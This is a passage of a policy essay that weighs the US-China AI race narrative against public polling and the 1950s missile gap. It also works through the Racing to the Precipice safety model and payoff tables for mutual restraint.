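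The ban would have suited both people who feared China and the technology industry, so the policy alone cannot show which motive was behind it. The positions people took are better evidence. Senator Josh Hawley, who had proposed cutting off AI cooperation with China, was among the ban's leading Republican opponents and has accused technology companies of trying to "flood the zone with money". Fear of China was not enough to make him, Blackburn or Amodei support the ban.

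Trump signed the order three days after announcing the H200 sales. If he thought the race was so close that Colorado's discrimination rules endangered the American lead, it is hard to see why he would sell China much better chips. He may have accepted Sacks's argument for keeping China dependent, but a simpler explanation is that both decisions gave large American technology companies what they wanted.

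### What the public prefers

Public opinion does not explain the resistance to regulation. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% wanted it to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt that is sympathetic to the race view. However, the question did not mention China.

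In a 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, half of voters wanted the United States to use its lead to enforce safety limits and strict testing that would keep any country from building a powerful AI system, while 23% wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China. In another question, 75% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats preferred a careful approach over being first. But the pollsters described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which made it hard to reject.

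Both polls are old by the standards of AI. In June 2026, Edelman said that AI was polling "mostly underwater", meaning that more people disliked it than liked it, and that opposition was strongest where companies wanted to build data centres. That month OpenAI reported that actors in China had used its models in influence operations aimed at American debates about AI. *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* (Rosen, 2026) treats these operations as an important new force in the fight over data centres. But an influence operation does not necessarily change anyone's mind, and people have their own reasons to object to a data centre next door.

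Polls also don't show how much people care. A senator can ignore a view that 80% of voters hold if few of them would change their vote over it.

### The missile gap

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) compares the technology industry's lobbying with past cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. The best-known American example is probably the missile gap, when officials overestimated the Soviet Union's missile force.

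In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Declassified intelligence estimates show how many Soviet intercontinental missiles American agencies then expected:

| Date of estimate | Soviet missiles | Period |
|---|---|---|
| August 1958 | 500 | 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 | Mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 | Mid-1961 |
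| September 1961 | 10 to 25 | September 1961 |
| Actual number in service | About 4 | 1961 |

The 1958 figure was an estimate of what the Soviet Union could build if it made the effort. Politicians repeated such figures as if they were forecasts, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged them by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. But his first missile was clumsy and expensive, and he deployed only a handful while his engineers worked on a better one.

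Several Americans gained from the overestimate of Soviet missiles. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, gave higher estimates than the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary, got some of his information from an executive at Convair, the company that made the Atlas missile. John F. Kennedy used the supposed missile gap against the Republicans in the 1960 election.

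U-2 spy planes had found no large missile force in the Soviet Union, but they had photographed only part of the country, so the missiles could have been elsewhere. In August 1960 the United States recovered the first film from a Corona spy satellite, whose single mission had photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. By September 1961 satellites had covered most of the likely launch areas, and analysts sharply cut their estimate of the Soviet missile force.

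Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap in the Soviet Union's favour. The administration still sped up its missile programmes the following month, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. It had other reasons to want them, since missiles in underground silos are harder to destroy than bombers. If a policy continues after its main public justification is gone, it probably never depended entirely on that justification.

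The comparison with AI is strongest for claims about China's intentions. Lovely criticized the USCC for inferring a race to AGI without showing that China had chosen to pursue one, much as politicians in the 1950s confused what Moscow could build with what it was building. In both cases, people who stood to gain supplied some of the alarming claims.

The comparison with the missile gap is much weaker for China's AI abilities. Anyone can download a leading Chinese model and test it, whereas nobody outside the Soviet government could inspect its missiles. The missile gap was also a claim that the United States was behind. Most officials today say that it is ahead and could lose its lead, so proof of an American lead does not refute them. Satellite photographs helped disprove the missile gap, but they cannot show whether China has decided to pursue AGI.

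AI companies also have commercial reasons to hurry, unlike missile makers, which sold only to governments. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that the real AGI race is mainly between American companies. If so, the companies would keep racing even without fear of China.

### Why knowing a rival's progress can be dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used a simple mathematical model to study how competition affects safety. Each team has a capability, which it gets by luck, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is

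score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If that team chose a safety level of 0.3, there is a 30% chance that the AI works as intended and a 70% chance of disaster. Suppose one team has a capability of 0.7 and chooses a safety level of 0.5, while its rival has a capability of 0.6 and chooses 0.3. The first team scores 0.2 (0.7 minus 0.5) and the second scores 0.3 (0.6 minus 0.3), so the less able and less careful team wins.

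The model also includes enmity, *e*, which measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The range of capability, *µ*, measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. The model assumes that the teams settle on levels of safety where no team could do better by changing only its own level.

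The table applies the model's formulas to two teams and gives the chance of disaster.

| Enmity and range of capability | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, disaster is least likely when the teams know nothing. A team that knows nothing can't tell whether cutting safety a little will change the result, but it knows that the cut makes disaster more likely if it wins. A leader that can see a close rival has to cut safety until the rival no longer finds it worthwhile to catch up. With full knowledge, the leader's safety level is the gap between the two teams divided by their enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. When *e* is 1, the chance of disaster is 20% with a gap of 0.8 and 75% with a gap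 of 0.25.

The model partly supports both sides of the current debate. In it, lower enmity always reduces the danger, which supports critics of the race story, who want less hostility. It also implies that a large lead lets the leader be more careful, which is Amodei's reason for wanting one. But capability in the model is a matter of luck, whereas a country that tries to widen its lead by denying its rival chips may also increase the enmity.

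*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence about how people behave in such races. Participants repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind that paid more but increased their chance of a setback if they won or tied. Their unsafe choices depended much more on how the race was going than on how large the risk was. However, the setback affected only the participant, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone.

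More recent theory complicates the advice to keep rivals ignorant. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose only once and can't make agreements. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh studied two firms that share the risk of disaster and choose how fast to advance, and found that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. Information about a rival can therefore be valuable when both sides are trying to stop, even if it is dangerous during a race.

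### When restraint is the better choice

People who favour racing often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects this description, arguing that racing increases the risks, that its advocates may overestimate the rewards, and that it makes the opponent more likely to race too. If this is right, each side may prefer to hold back when it trusts the other to do the same.

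The difference comes down to the order in which a country ranks four outcomes. These illustrative payoffs run from 1, the worst, to 4, the best:

| Outcome for one country | Prisoner's dilemma | Restraint preferred if mutual |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back alone | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a country always scores one point more by racing than by holding back. In the other case, the best choice depends on *p*, the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back scores 4*p* + (1 − *p*) on average and racing scores 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is above 50%.

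Leaders who think AGI would give them lasting dominance at little risk will most want to race while the other side holds back, and they will race whether or not they trust the other side. Those who seriously fear losing control have more reason to prefer mutual restraint. But even they will race if convinced that the other side is racing, so an exaggerated story about China could become true. Transformer reports that a participant at a Shanghai conference said the AI Action Plan's opening line about a race for dominance made it harder for Chinese advocates of safety rules to argue their case. This is one person's account, but it describes how the story could lower *p* on the Chinese side.

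Some cooperation requires very little trust. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Washington only had to believe that Moscow wanted to keep control of its own bombs. They suggest sharing methods for keeping AI under control for the same reason. Some of these methods could also make a rival's models more useful, so officials would have to choose which to share.
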